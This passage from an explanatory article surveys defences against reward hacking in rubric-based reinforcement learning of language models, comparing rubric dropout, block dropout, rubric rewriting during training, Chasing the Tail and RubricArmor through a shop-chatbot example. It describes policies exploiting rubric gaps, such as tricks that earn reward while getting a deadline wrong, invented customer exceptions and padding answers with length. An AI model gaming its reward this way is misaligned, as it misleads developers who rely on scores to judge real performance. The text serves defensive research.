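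The reason dropout helps is less clear. On average, it changes only the overall scale of the differences in reward between answers, so a trick that raised an answer's reward before still does. Dropout mainly adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Minglai Yang and colleagues think this stops the policy from relying too heavily on any one criterion, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

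The noise can also affect the criterion that matters most. If the shop dropped two of its five criteria at random, the deadline would be missing from 40% of the scores. In those cases, a reply that got the deadline wrong but included every minor item would get full marks.

Near-duplicate criteria cause a different problem, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick when another is dropped. If three criteria all reward a definite deadline and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three are absent 50% of the time. The researchers report that this improved Claude's scores further at the same dropout rate.

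### Rewriting the rubric as the policy changes

Dropout never adds a criterion, so it can't penalise something the rubric omits. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, which compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an open research agent trained with rubrics that also change along with the policy. If the shop's chatbot began to invent exceptions for regular customers, a model comparing its new replies with older ones could detect this and write a criterion against it.

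Haocheng Yang and colleagues criticise methods of this kind, including OnlineRubrics, for learning from whatever answers are available instead of looking for ones that exploit the rubric. That objection is weaker when the answers come from a policy in training, because the policy has already adapted to the current criteria and its answers are likely to contain exploits that work.

Revising the rubric during training has other drawbacks. The extra comparisons take computing time, and scores from different versions of the rubric aren't comparable, so developers need a fixed test to measure progress. The model that writes the new criteria may also share the judge's blind spots. If neither checks the returns rule, comparing two replies that give different wrong deadlines may produce only a criterion about tone.

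### Distinguishing excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet the basic criteria, so the rubric no longer distinguishes them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses this by building criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. For the shop, two replies might both give the right deadline, but only one might mention that the customer's 30 days end tomorrow.

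*Chasing the Tail* was the strongest competitor in the RubricArmor experiments. It predicted the better answer 74.0% of the time, 3.9 percentage points more often than directly written rubrics did. It also raised the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 22.8%, close to RubricArmor's 24.3%.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy, its win rate was slightly higher than RubricArmor's before correcting for length (40.0% vs. 39.6%) but lower afterward (31.9% vs. 33.6%), so some of its advantage came from longer answers. Comparing two strong answers can make extra detail look like excellence, and it can't reveal a fault they share.

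### Which defence fits which problem

| Defence | Judging errors | Missing criteria | Compensation | Test with an adapting optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups or one overall score | Little direct help | Some, through failure clauses | Reduced | Policies trained for 300 steps |
| Roy and colleagues' edits | Clearer instructions | Some | Reduced by caps and prerequisites | Attacker model, but no trained policy |
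| RubricArmor | Clearer criteria | Main target | Little help | Attacker model, then trained policies |
| Rubric Dropout | Less reliance on any one criterion | No help | No direct help | Policies trained for 600 steps |
| Rewriting during training | Depends on the new criteria | Main target | Little help | A policy in training, by design |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Little direct help | Finer distinctions between strong answers | Little help | Trained policies |

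The figures for grouping, edited criteria, RubricArmor and dropout come from the teams that developed them. The figures for *Chasing the Tail* come from a competing team. That makes them more independent in one way, but the competing team had an interest in its own method doing better.

The shop could combine several of these defences by giving credit only when the deadline is right, giving the judge the returns rule, and testing the wording with fresh attacks. The combination needs its own test because some defences may conflict. For example, dropping a required criterion at random would remove the requirement.

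Publishing a rubric also differs from training a policy, because the trained policies learned from scores without reading the criteria, while the chatbot firm could read every cap and warning. If the rubric had a clause against citing "section 4", the firm would know to stop using that phrase and try another. The shop would then need to let an attacker read the final wording and try again, since the old attacks were written for an earlier version.
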